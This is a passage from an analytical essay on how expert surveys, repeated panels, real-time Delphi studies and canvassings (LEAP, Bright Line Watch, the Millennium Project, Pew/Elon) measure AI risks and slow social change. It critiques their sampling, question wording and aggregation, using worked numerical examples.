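Saeri and colleagues accept the main objections to their probabilities. They write that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. To address this and self-selection, they propose repeating the survey over time and reweighting the sample. Repeating the survey would show whether the same people change their views, but neither change would show what people who never volunteered think.

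Saeri and colleagues argue that the panel's estimates are consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, because anything from about 2 percent upwards is within a factor of ten of 18 percent. The question they cite from the forecasting site Metaculus is also about a different event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but their threshold for a catastrophe is around 800 million deaths, so Saeri and colleagues are right that the figures can't be compared directly.

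The best-known finding, which MIT's public summary puts in a headline, is that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related, so the finding does not show that one is nearly certain. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If they always happened together, it would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the risks also overlap by definition. Power centralisation includes "increased societal inequality", so a single widening of the gap between rich and poor could count under two headings.

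Saeri and colleagues also say that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. They cite guidelines from two US agencies that run dams, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers. Dam engineers can compare their estimates with a long record of dams that failed and dams that held. The panel had no such record for power centralisation, and Saeri and colleagues point out that a modest change to the scale could move a risk across the 10 percent line. An official could still reasonably decide that a 3 percent chance of a million deaths is intolerable too. But a 3 percent chance that workers lose $100 billion, or that investors do, calls for a different response, and the published percentages don't distinguish between these outcomes.

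## How can expert panels track a slow change over years?

A single survey, such as the one by Saeri and colleagues, can't show whether a risk is growing, and even two may not be enough. If a second panel rates the loss of human agency as worse than the first panel did a year earlier, AI may have taken over more decisions, but the experts may also have become stricter, or different experts may have replied.

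Asking people once how things are now and how they used to be is not a reliable way to track change, according to evidence from Bright Line Watch, a project that regularly asks political scientists and the public to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that Democrats looking back in July 2026 gave 2017 an average of 63 and 2024 an average of 52, a fall of 11 points. Democrats who answered in those years had given averages of 56 and 62, a rise of six. The researchers think Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 has probably lowered later ratings of that year. Experts may remember better than the public, but knowing what happened next could also affect their ratings of the past.

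### The same people and the same question

In a repeated panel, organisers ask the same people the same question, in the same words, at intervals. AI Impacts instead surveys a new sample each time, which can show that a field's answers have changed but not whether any individual has changed their mind. The interval between rounds of a repeated panel is a compromise, because after a month many people remember their old answer and repeat it, and after five years many have left the panel.

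In an invented example, nine panelists forecast the percentage of adults who will use AI for companionship every day in 2030. A year later, two of them, A and B, don't reply, and the other seven repeat their first answers.

| Panelist | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Second wave | – | – | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |

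The median rises from 15 to 20, so a newspaper could report that experts had raised their forecast by a third, although nobody changed their mind. The organisers can catch this mistake by comparing only the seven people who answered both times, whose median stayed at 20.

They can also correct the panel's median, because unlike the organisers of a one-off survey, they know the missing panelists' earlier answers. Of the three panelists who began at 10 or below, only C remains. Counting C's answer three times brings the total weight back to nine and the median back to 15. Like the reweighting of Karger and colleagues' economists, this works only if A and B would have answered much as C did.

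An average can also stay the same while opinions change in opposite directions. From February–March to July 2026, the American public's average rating of democracy stayed at about 52, while the average fell from 64 to 59 among Republicans and rose from 45 to 50 among Democrats.

### Monthly surveys until 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, and Murphy and colleagues plan to run a survey every month for at least three years. The tenth survey closed in July 2026, slightly behind the monthly schedule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90, and both groups gave written reasons.

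Most LEAP surveys have their own subject, such as science, robotics or security, so the panelists mostly answer new questions. The panel tracks a change in opinion only when the Institute repeats an old question. But each forecast already describes a trajectory, because the panelists give values for several dates. For the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, the median expert forecast was 4 percent for 2025 and 8 percent for 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* on Manifold, a prediction-market site that borrowed the question. For 2030, the experts' forecast was 18 percent and the public's was 10 percent.

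The table gives the median expert's forecasts, in percent, for three other gradual changes. The hiring figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Indicator | Latest value | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 1 | 7 | 12 |
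| Share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7 | about 7 | 7.8 |

The experts expect a recent drop in the hiring share to last, and some of them gave AI as a reason. Their forecast looks like no change because the share had already fallen from 15 percent, its level in both 2019 and 2023. The companionship forecast is harder to read as good or bad news, because someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be replacing friends or may have had nobody to talk to.

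Later surveys came closer to the slow harms that worry Kulveit and colleagues. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect people's abilities over the next 20 years. Fifty-eight percent of experts expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 37 percent of the public. About two-thirds of each group expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. The answers on decisions don't rule out dependence on AI, because people could decide better with its help and worse without it.

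The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth survey, from May and June. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects the number to stay at about two through 2040, but gives roughly a 25 percent chance of four or more if AI progress is rapid. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

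The tenth survey, in June and July, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects rapid progress to lift growth in advanced economies to 5 percent in 2050, from about 2 percent over the past two decades. But most groups expect the world's average life satisfaction, now 5.44 out of 10, to reach only 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040 in any scenario. Panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic hardly moved it. If they are right, life satisfaction is a poor indicator for tracking diffuse harms, because a serious harm could leave it almost unchanged.

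### The first repeated question

Nine months after the first survey, the Institute again asked experts about AI's impact on society by 2040, using Nate Silver's scale. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance of level 9 or above, up from 32 percent in the first survey.

The Institute also calculated an expected level for each person, using the same method as for mean severity in the MIT-led study. The table gives the group averages.

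| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, so a change in membership can't explain the rise in their averages. But those 264 may not represent the whole panel. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in the second survey. If the first survey was about as large, the comparison leaves out roughly a fifth of its respondents.

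Individuals moved much more than the averages suggest. Of those who answered twice, 15 percent raised their expected level by more than one step and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. Some of this must be noise, because few people would divide 100 points among ten levels the same way two days in a row. The Institute could measure the noise by asking a few dozen members the same question twice, two weeks apart, when little has happened in between. Until then, the small average rise is better evidence of a change in opinion than any one person's revision, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average.

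The gap between experts and superforecasters also shrank, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups had watched the same nine months of AI progress, and superforecasters may have needed to update more. But the Institute publishes the panel's results, and Murphy and colleagues expect members to compare their forecasts with everyone else's. Repeating a question therefore resembles a Delphi round in which members get feedback months before their second answer, so some of the narrowing could come from conformity.

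Members may also learn in other ways. A political scientist who has answered ten surveys about AI has probably read more about it than colleagues who have answered none, and may no longer think like them. The usual remedy is to recruit some new members before each repeat and ask them the same question. If they answer differently from old members with similar backgrounds, being on the panel has probably changed the old members' views. To isolate the effect of publishing results, the Institute could hide them from a random half of the panel until after the repeat, although those members could look them up.

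### A Delphi without rounds

Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease introduced the real-time Delphi in 2006. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work because it wanted a faster way to collect judgments for urgent decisions.

Participants fill in an online form that shows, beside each question, the group's current average or median and the number of people who have answered. They can read the reasons others have given, without names, and add their own. The software updates the group's figure each time someone saves an answer. If an answer is far from the group's, the software flags it and asks for a reason. Participants can return and change their answers until the organisers close the study.

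Real-time Delphi studies save organisers months, and nobody has to wait for a facilitator. In 2011, Tobias Gnatzy and colleagues compared a real-time study with a conventional one and found no significant difference in the final results. This is fairly reassuring about the change of format, but it doesn't show that either method is accurate.

The main new risk of showing experts a running median is that early answers anchor later ones. Suppose five experts privately favour forecasts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. They answer one at a time, and each after the first enters a figure halfway between their own view and the median of the answers so far. If they answer from lowest to highest, they enter about 10, 15, 21, 27.5 and 34, with a median of 21. In the reverse order, the median is about 39. In a conventional Delphi, all five would answer before seeing any other answers, so the first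 median would be 30 in any order.

The early experts could fix this by coming back, but busy people often don't. A simple safeguard is to hide the group's figure until the participant has saved a first answer. The software should keep that answer so the organisers can compare the median of the first, independent answers with the final median.

A real-time Delphi could stay open for years to track a slow change, but its median would mix old and new answers. If 30 people answered in January and ten in October, the October median would mostly reflect what people thought in January. Organisers would have to date every answer and ask people to confirm or replace it after, say, six months, which would make the study very similar to a repeated panel.

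### A working precedent

Bright Line Watch is one of the best examples of experts tracking a slow institutional change because it has repeated the same 0-to-100 rating since 2017. Its 29th survey drew 568 political scientists in July 2026, and its 30th drew 492 expert responses that October, shortly before the midterm elections.

| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
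| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

The rating fell by 12 points within about three months of Trump's election, to a level below anything in his first term. The speed of the drop suggests that the experts were responding to events, or to what they feared would follow. The number of respondents varies, and the expert averages are unweighted, so a change of one or two points may mean little.

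Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) notes that the winter survey overlapped with the US military strike in Venezuela on 3 January. According to *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*, published on the conservative commentary site Liberty Nation, the experts' rating of US democracy was 60 before American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and 56 afterwards. The site treats the drop as a sign of bias. That seems too quick, because an expert could reasonably think that a president who orders such a strike faces weaker checks on his power. Different people also replied before and after the strike. Still, a four-point drop within weeks suggests that ratings of a slow change partly reflect the latest news.

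There is better evidence of pessimism in the experts' forecasts. Bright Line Watch itself adjusts them for a "record of excess pessimism". In September 2025, experts expected the rating to fall by 2027 (Dartmouth, *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag*, 2025), but so far it has risen. Before the 2026 midterms, most expected prominent Republicans to deny the legitimacy of the results. *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) reports that this did not happen. Brendan Nyhan, a co-director of Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt that the clear result had made denial hard.

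Pessimistic forecasts don't prove that the experts' ratings of the present are too low. The experts raised their rating by seven points while the same president was in office, so their ratings reflect more than dislike of him. Wike (2026), in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, also finds that several evaluations of US democracy fell in 2025. This supports the experts' ratings, but the support would be weaker if the other evaluations relied on experts who shared the same mood.

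Bright Line Watch already has part of the safeguard that would help V-Dem. Its experts have rated invented countries on the same scale, giving an illiberal democracy 47 and a strong one 93. They could rate the same descriptions in every survey.

### When questions and indicators age

Keeping the wording fixed is hard because a question can become outdated or turn out to contain a mistake. When the Institute repeats its question on work hours, it will have to decide whether to show the original baseline of 2 percent or the later estimate of 4.1 percent. Showing the later estimate would be more honest, but that change alone could raise the forecasts.

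When the baseline in a question changes, the organisers can show the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half for one round. Suppose the original forecast for 2030 was 18 percent, and the half that sees the old baseline now gives a median of 20 while the other half gives 26. Two points of the eight-point rise then reflect a change of opinion, and the other six come from the new baseline. After that round, the organisers can drop the old version and still connect the two series. The same method works when a question has to be reworded because a phrase such as "generative AI" has fallen out of use.

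Researchers must also choose between asking about a fixed date and asking about a fixed number of years ahead. The year 2040 is 15 years away in 2025 but only ten years away in 2030. A fixed date is best for seeing whether people have changed their minds, because every answer concerns the same outcome. Asking about "15 years from now" in each survey shows whether people expect change to speed up, but the outcome is different every time.

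An indicator can also stop measuring the same thing even if its wording stays the same. In late 2025, the median expert on LEAP expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the same score on two sets may not show the same ability. A commenter on the Institute's report added that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Organisers can guard against changes in the problems by naming a fixed edition of the benchmark and running old and new editions side by side for a while.

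Slow social indicators can become misleading in less obvious ways. If every word processor and email program includes generative AI, nearly all office hours may count as "assisted" whether or not anyone depends on the help. Before that happens, a panel would need to add a more demanding question, such as the share of work hours in which people could not finish their tasks if the AI were unavailable for a day. The count of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies also rises if an authoritarian country's economy grows enough to enter the top ten, even though no democracy has changed. A question that tracks each of the eight democracies now on that list by name would avoid this.

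## What has the Millennium Project asked about work, technology and AGI?

The Millennium Project, a non-profit think tank in Washington, more often asks what governments should do, whereas the panels described so far mostly estimate what will happen. Jerome Glenn founded it in 1996 with Theodore Gordon, one of the inventors of the real-time Delphi, and its two large AI studies use that method.

The Millennium Project has more than 70 "Nodes", groups of people and organisations around the world that find participants and run workshops. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* offers governments confidential briefings and help with national strategies. It also reports that the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked Glenn to chair an expert panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI) because of the project's work.

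### Unemployment to 2050

The earlier study concerned work and technology. Daheim and Wintermann's *2050* reports that 298 people, whom the Nodes had picked as leading experts, answered the study's first questionnaire. Of the respondents, 37 percent came from Europe and 33 percent from North America, and men outnumbered women four to one.

Participants estimated what percentage of the world could be unemployed if political and economic systems stayed the same while technology kept accelerating. The average estimates were 11 percent in 2020, 16 in 2030, 20 in 2040 and 24 in 2050, based on 279 answers according to Extrapolations' *Unemployment Rates to 2050*. Unemployment at the time was about 6 percent.

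Only the panel's estimate for 2020 can be checked so far. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that compiles these figures, puts unemployment at between 6 and 7 percent that year, when a pandemic had closed much of the world economy. By 2024 the rate was about 5 percent. It would have to triple by 2030 to match the panel's next estimate.

The panel could defend its forecasts by pointing to the question's wording. "Percent of the world" need not mean the official unemployment rate. The International Labour Organization's wider measure, which adds people who want a job but aren't looking for one, stood at about 11 percent in 2023. But Daheim and Wintermann compare the forecasts with the official 6 percent, and the wider measure was already far above that in 2015. The panel could also point out that many governments paid firms to keep their workers in 2020, so systems did not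 stay the same. That doesn't explain why unemployment did not rise between 2015 and 2019.

Daheim and Wintermann report that participants with more expertise gave higher estimates of unemployment. Those with more forecasting experience expected 27 percent unemployment in 2050, while those with less expected 21 percent. Those with more expertise in AI and technology expected 14 percent in 2020, which was further from the truth than the panel's 11 percent. Participants rated their own expertise, and the organisers had no test questions like those Cooke uses to decide whom to trust. The 2020 result counts against the better-informed group, but one date is too little to show that it will also be wrong about 2050.

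Some participants expected 50 percent unemployment or even "nearly total unemployment", which raised the average. If a tenth of the panel had said 90 percent, the other nine-tenths would have averaged less than 17 percent.

Reports of the panel's average became less exact. One of Daheim and Wintermann's headings says that unemployment could increase "by" 24 percent, rather than to 24 percent, which would take it from 6 percent to only 7.4. The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), the draft of the final report, says that a growing body of AI experts believes half the world could be unemployed by 2050, about double the panel's average.

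### Three scenarios and 93 actions

The project used the answers to write three scenarios, which participants reviewed in further Delphi rounds. Each divides a global workforce of 6 billion people in 2050 differently (in billions):

| Scenario | Employed | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
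| If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualization Economy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first scenario, new industries create about as many jobs as machines remove, while large companies grow beyond government control. In the second, politicians make no long-term plans, and organised crime buys government decisions. In the third, the cost of living falls far enough by the mid-2030s for governments to pay everyone a basic income, and people without jobs are moving into self-employment. The panel's average of 24 percent unemployment would be about 1.4 billion people in this workforce, which lies between the scenarios.

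The scenarios are stories that give dates for some events. The turmoil scenario has world unemployment passing 15 to 20 percent in the early 2020s, so anyone using it in a workshop today would first have to rewrite the events set in years that have already passed.

The Nodes then held about 30 workshops on how to respond. The number of countries involved differs by source. The draft report lists 19 and a European network, the project's website gives 20, and the project's press release *STEM Education Is Not Enough to Address the Future of Work* gives 29. The workshops produced more than 250 suggestions, which the project condensed to 93 actions. Five more Delphi panels then rated each action for effectiveness and feasibility.

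The panel on government rated a national agency that forecasts technology and its effects as the most effective proposal, at 7.12 out of 10, and a tax on the work of robots as the least effective, at 5.84. On the education panel, teaching about the future as schools teach history ranked second of 20. The forecasting agency and the teaching proposal may be good ideas, but both would give futurists more work, and futurists were prominent among the study's participants. A panel with fewer futurists might have ranked them differently.

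### 55 leaders, 22 questions

The second study is about AGI, which the project defines as AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at least as well as people can. It deals mostly with keeping control of such systems and less with gradual harms, although it also covers who would own them and which institutions would supervise them.

For the first phase, the project collected the views of 55 experts and "thought leaders" on 22 questions. The 55 included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Millennium Project (2023) says it interviewed about 25 of them and "documented" another 30. Its listed sources for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are YouTube and the company's blog.

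Matching public statements to a questionnaire is a reasonable way to learn what busy people think, but it isn't elicitation. People who never saw a question can't object to its wording, and some of the wording is open to objection. One question was about the enforcement powers that would make "the UN Agency" effective, although no such agency exists. The phase was useful mainly as a source of proposals for the next one.

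### How many people took part?

The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes the second phase as a real-time Delphi survey of 335 people from 65 countries. The project's full report on that phase, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), says 338 people signed in and 229 gave at least one answer. The 335 must therefore count people who signed in, perhaps after a small correction. The report also says 113 people gave no answers, which would leave 225 who did, rather than 229.

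Between 179 and 190 people rated each model of a governing body. The report gives no count for the individual requirements. The project's website says that 335 people "assessed" the proposals, but this overstates the number, because according to the report some of them signed in only to read the list.

### Requirements for governing AGI

Participants rated 41 possible requirements from 1 to 10. The report ranks them by the percentage of ratings that were 9 or 10. These were the highest and the lowest:

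| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 (percent) |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its human-controlled off-switch or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75 |
| It must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74 |
| It must not allow unauthorised people or machines to operate or change it | 73 |
| People and automatic systems can turn it off when it breaks its operating rules | 70 |
| Software inside every AGI audits it continuously and connects it to national governance systems | 29 |
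| It has a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29 |
| The UN agency learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28 |

A low percentage doesn't mean that people opposed a requirement, because an 8 counts the same as a 1. One participant gave two proposals an 8 and called them sound, but doubted that the UN could carry them out. Another gave a 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence, partly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely. Both ratings are sensible, but the participants used the scale to judge different things.

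Sixty percent of participants gave a 9 or 10 to respecting Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, more than twice the percentage who rated learning from real weapons treaties that highly. As one participant pointed out, the laws are a plot device that Asimov showed to be contradictory. People may have been endorsing the general idea that machines should not harm us, but the result would be of little use in drafting a treaty.

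The ratings also had little influence on the report's recommendations, which include all three of the lowest-rated requirements. The one about weapons treaties comes first in the list for the UN.

The questionnaire assumed much that it could have asked about. Four of its first six questions concerned how a UN agency should certify national licences for non-military AGI, but respondents could not vote against having the agency and could express doubts only in the comment boxes. One preferred private competition to public regulation, and another expected AGI to come first from military research, which the licences would not cover. The report's summary says that most of the panel agreed that governance must be both global and national, but none of the 12 questions asked about this.

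### Five models of a governing body

Participants also rated how effective five models would be. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, firms, academics and others, working with narrow AI systems that each carry out a set function | 51 | 30 | 20 |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with other UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47 | 29 | 24 |
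| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns, built by many developers | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few computing centres under international supervision | 42 | 23 | 36 |
| A UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41 | 33 | 26 |

Only the first model had a majority, with favourable ratings from 90 of 179 raters. The order of the rest means little, since the second and third are nearly tied at 85 and 84. The proposal to concentrate the chips, which the project credits to Yudkowsky, is almost level with the last one in the published ranking, but it had far more opponents. Some participants feared that it would favour a few companies or attract hackers. Others thought that too many people already have the hardware.

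This lukewarm faith in international bodies is new. Daheim and Wintermann noted that hardly any experts in the work study mentioned national governments, the EU or the UN as a possible source of a solution. The two panels had different members and subjects, but the questionnaires probably contributed to the difference too, because only the second asked every participant about a UN agency.

For the third phase, five authors, including Glenn and Ben Goertzel, wrote scenarios of AGI governance to 2035 that range from failure to success. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, the network used in the questionnaire as an example of decentralised development. The project has described the scenarios as being in peer review.

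### Collecting ideas

The Millennium Project doesn't claim to be forecasting. The 2019 draft says its focus is on what to do, not on "how many people will be unemployed by when". Daheim and Wintermann write that the aim is to identify options for acting now. The Millennium Project's *Global Scenarios and National Workshops to Address Future Work/Technology Dynamics* (2015) presents the unemployment result as a warning that the world will face massive unemployment unless work and economics change. The miss in 2020 therefore counts less against the study than it would against a forecasting tournament. But the project chose to ask for percentages at four dates and put the 24 percent among its main findings, so readers can fairly judge it by those numbers.

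The method has strengths as a way of collecting ideas. Latin America supplied 19 percent of the AGI panel and Asia 17 percent, much larger shares than on the MIT-led panel, though Africa supplied only 3 percent. The comments also include objections useful to a drafter. Several participants warned that switching off an AGI could itself do harm, for example in a hospital that depends on it. Another thought that a log of every use, which the questionnaire compared to a flight recorder, would be "an open door for privacy violations".

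The percentages are much weaker evidence than the comments. The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) invited everyone who studied or worked on the subject, and told them to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with. People who thought a UN agency was unrealistic had little reason to help design one. Glenn and Gordon, who organised the study, are both listed as participants, so they may have rated their own proposals.

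### An index of the future

The project also tracks slow change with the State of the Future Index, which combines many indicators into one number. The index has 28 variables in *State of the Future Index (28 variables)* and 32 in the Mixed Bag scenario. Experts judge how much each indicator matters and the best and worst values it could plausibly reach in ten years. The best and worst values put indicators measured in percentages, years and dollars on a common scale.

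In a simplified version with invented numbers, each indicator's score is its distance from the worst value divided by the distance between the worst and best values.

| Indicator | Worst | Best | Now | In ten years | Score now | Score in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, percent | 15 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Income share of the richest tenth, percent | 50 | 30 | 34 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
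| Life expectancy, years | 70 | 80 | 74 | 77 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Internet users, percent | 60 | 100 | 70 | 90 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the index rises from 0.59 to 0.64, although unemployment has increased by half and the gap between the rich and everyone else has widened. If the experts give the first two indicators double weight, the index falls from 0.68 to 0.61, so whether it shows improvement depends on how important the experts consider each indicator.

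The best and worst values also affect the index. If the experts had set the worst value for unemployment at 25 percent instead of 15, the same rise from 6 to 9 percent would have lowered that indicator by 0.15 points instead of 0.30. A panel that sets a more extreme worst value therefore makes the index less sensitive to a moderate decline.

An AI-driven decline would lower the real index if it raised unemployment or inequality quickly enough to outweigh gains in other indicators. The index would probably miss the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people grow richer and healthier while losing influence, because its indicators don't measure who makes decisions. In the project's fictional Mixed Bag scenario, for example, organised crime manipulates governments and a billion people are unemployed or in transition, yet the index is forecast to improve by 3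 percent a year.

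## What do the Pew and Elon University canvassings show?

The comments in the Millennium Project's AGI study were more useful than its percentages. Since 2004, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina have run studies in which comments are the main result. They call these studies canvassings, meaning that they invite many experts to answer and comment but don't claim that those who reply represent the field.

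### An open invitation

The organisers email thousands of people, ask them one or a few multiple-choice questions, and invite them to explain their answers. They sort the explanations into themes and publish many at length, under the writers' names unless the writers prefer to stay anonymous. The mailing list includes people who made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, people found for earlier canvassings, and academics, officials, executives and activists. Recipients may pass the link on, so nobody knows exactly how many people saw it.

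Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts*, which covers the 2023 report, describes the sample as "nonscientific, nonrandom, opt-in". The organisers invited more than 10,000 "experts and members of the interested public", and 540, or about 5 percent, replied. Of those who gave their main area of interest, 15 percent were futurists or consultants and 7 percent were technology developers or administrators.

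Lee Rainie led Pew's internet research for 24 years before moving to Elon, where he and Janna Anderson have continued the series without Pew. The series covered robots and jobs as early as 2014. The table summarises five reports on AI since 2018.

| Report | Replies | Main question | Answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 979 | Will most people be better off by 2030? | Yes 63, no 37 |
| 2023 | 540 | By 2035, will designers leave people easily in control of most decisions that machines help with? | Yes 44, no 56 |
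| 2024 | Over 300 | How will AI affect life and society by 2040? | No single split |
| 2025 | About 300 | How will AI change "the essence of being human" by 2035? | Better and worse equally 50, mostly worse 23, mostly better 16, little change 6 |
| 2026 | 386 | How soon will AI play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems? | Within ten years 82 |

### Better off, or in control?

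*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) gave experts two options for 2030. Either AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them", leaving most people better off, or it would reduce "human autonomy and agency" so much that most people would not be better off. Each option joins a claim about freedom to a claim about welfare. An expert who expects people to become richer, healthier and less free, the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, can't accurately choose either. An expert who expects mass unemployment but no loss of autonomy has the same problem. According to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018), 25 people chose neither option. The published shares of 63 and 37 percent add up to 100, so they seem to leave those people out.

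"Not better off" also covers people who expect no change, but Kelleher (2018) reported it as "worse" in the Fortune article *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*.

The next question, in Anderson and Rainie (2023), *The Future of Human Agency*, was only about control, but respondents still read it differently. Stephen Downes, who works on digital technologies at Canada's National Research Council, published his reply as a blog post, also titled *The Future of Human Agency* (2023). He found that the question could mean that technology that leaves people in control could exist, that some of it will exist, or that most technology will be like that. He expected such technology to exist but thought companies would have no incentive to offer it, so he could have answered yes under the first two readings and no under the third.

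J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University expected people to ask "which humans are in control" rather than whether humans are. For example, when a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank's managers may have full control over the decision while the applicant has none.

Anderson and Rainie found three main themes among the 44 percent who answered yes. One was that the future would bring both more and less human agency, which is not a clear yes. Pew's account of the method also describes this group as people who "hope or expect" that designers will leave humans in control, but an expert who hopes for that may well expect the opposite.

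The pessimistic share was 37 percent in the first report and 56 percent in the second, but this doesn't show that pessimism rose, because the questions were different. The first was about whether people will be better off and the second was about who controls decisions, so someone whose views never changed could have been counted as an optimist in the first report and a pessimist in the second.

### Twelve human capacities

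*Technology experts, general public forecast impact of artificial intelligence by 2040*, Elon University's first report without Pew, compares a canvassing of experts with a poll of 1,021 Americans. Both groups worried most about privacy. The experts were far more worried than the public about wealth inequality and somewhat less worried about jobs.

For the 2025 report "Being Human in 2035", respondents judged how AI would change twelve human capacities. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* lists nine they expected to change mostly for the worse, including empathy, mental well-being, deep thinking and the sense of agency. They expected curiosity, decision-making and creativity to change mostly for the better. Yet only 23 percent expected the overall effect on being human to be mostly negative.

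These answers can be consistent. Suppose ten people each expect harm to seven of twelve capacities and gains in the other five, but disagree about which. They make 70 predictions of harm in total. If three capacities receive four each, the other nine share 58, or six or seven each. A majority then expects harm to each of those nine, although each person could fairly describe the overall picture as mixed. The capacities also differ in importance, and someone might think that better decisions make up for several smaller losses.

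In July 2025, Elon put the same questions to the American public. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,005 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling and weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points.

| Overall effect on being human by 2035 (percent) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Better and worse in fairly equal measure | 50 | 41 |
| Mostly for the worse | 23 | 25 |
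| Mostly for the better | 16 | 9 |

The two groups look alike on this question, but the public expected more harm than good for all twelve capacities. According to Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*, 49 percent of the public expected a mostly negative effect on people's sense of agency and 11 percent a mostly positive one. The public was much more pessimistic than the experts about creativity, curiosity and decision-making. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from expertise, because the experts volunteered and the public was properly sampled.

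### A warning about drift

The newest canvassing, reported in Anderson and Rainie (2026), *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, is the most concerned with diffuse risk. The organisers invited more than 4,000 experts between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 386 answered at least one question and 251 wrote a reply to the open one. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reports 249 written replies and roughly 330 to 360 answers to each multiple-choice question.

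While 82 percent of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years, another 13 percent expected this in 10 to 20 years. Asked about the period they had chosen, 56 percent said that AI would by then "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. These verbs cover very different things, from a map that influences a driver by suggesting a route to a system that controls people by stopping their benefit payments. The 56 percent would include an expert who expects AI to make suggestions about nearly everything but decide nothing, so the figure is not a forecast that people will lose control.

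Forty-five percent expected most people to be only a little resilient or not at all resilient in adjusting to AI, and 53 percent expected them to be somewhat or very resilient. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether most people would be satisfied with AI's influence over their lives. In Anderson and Rainie's summary, 33 percent expected most people to be satisfied and 31 percent expected them to be dissatisfied, but in the detailed tables the figures are 31 and 32 percent.

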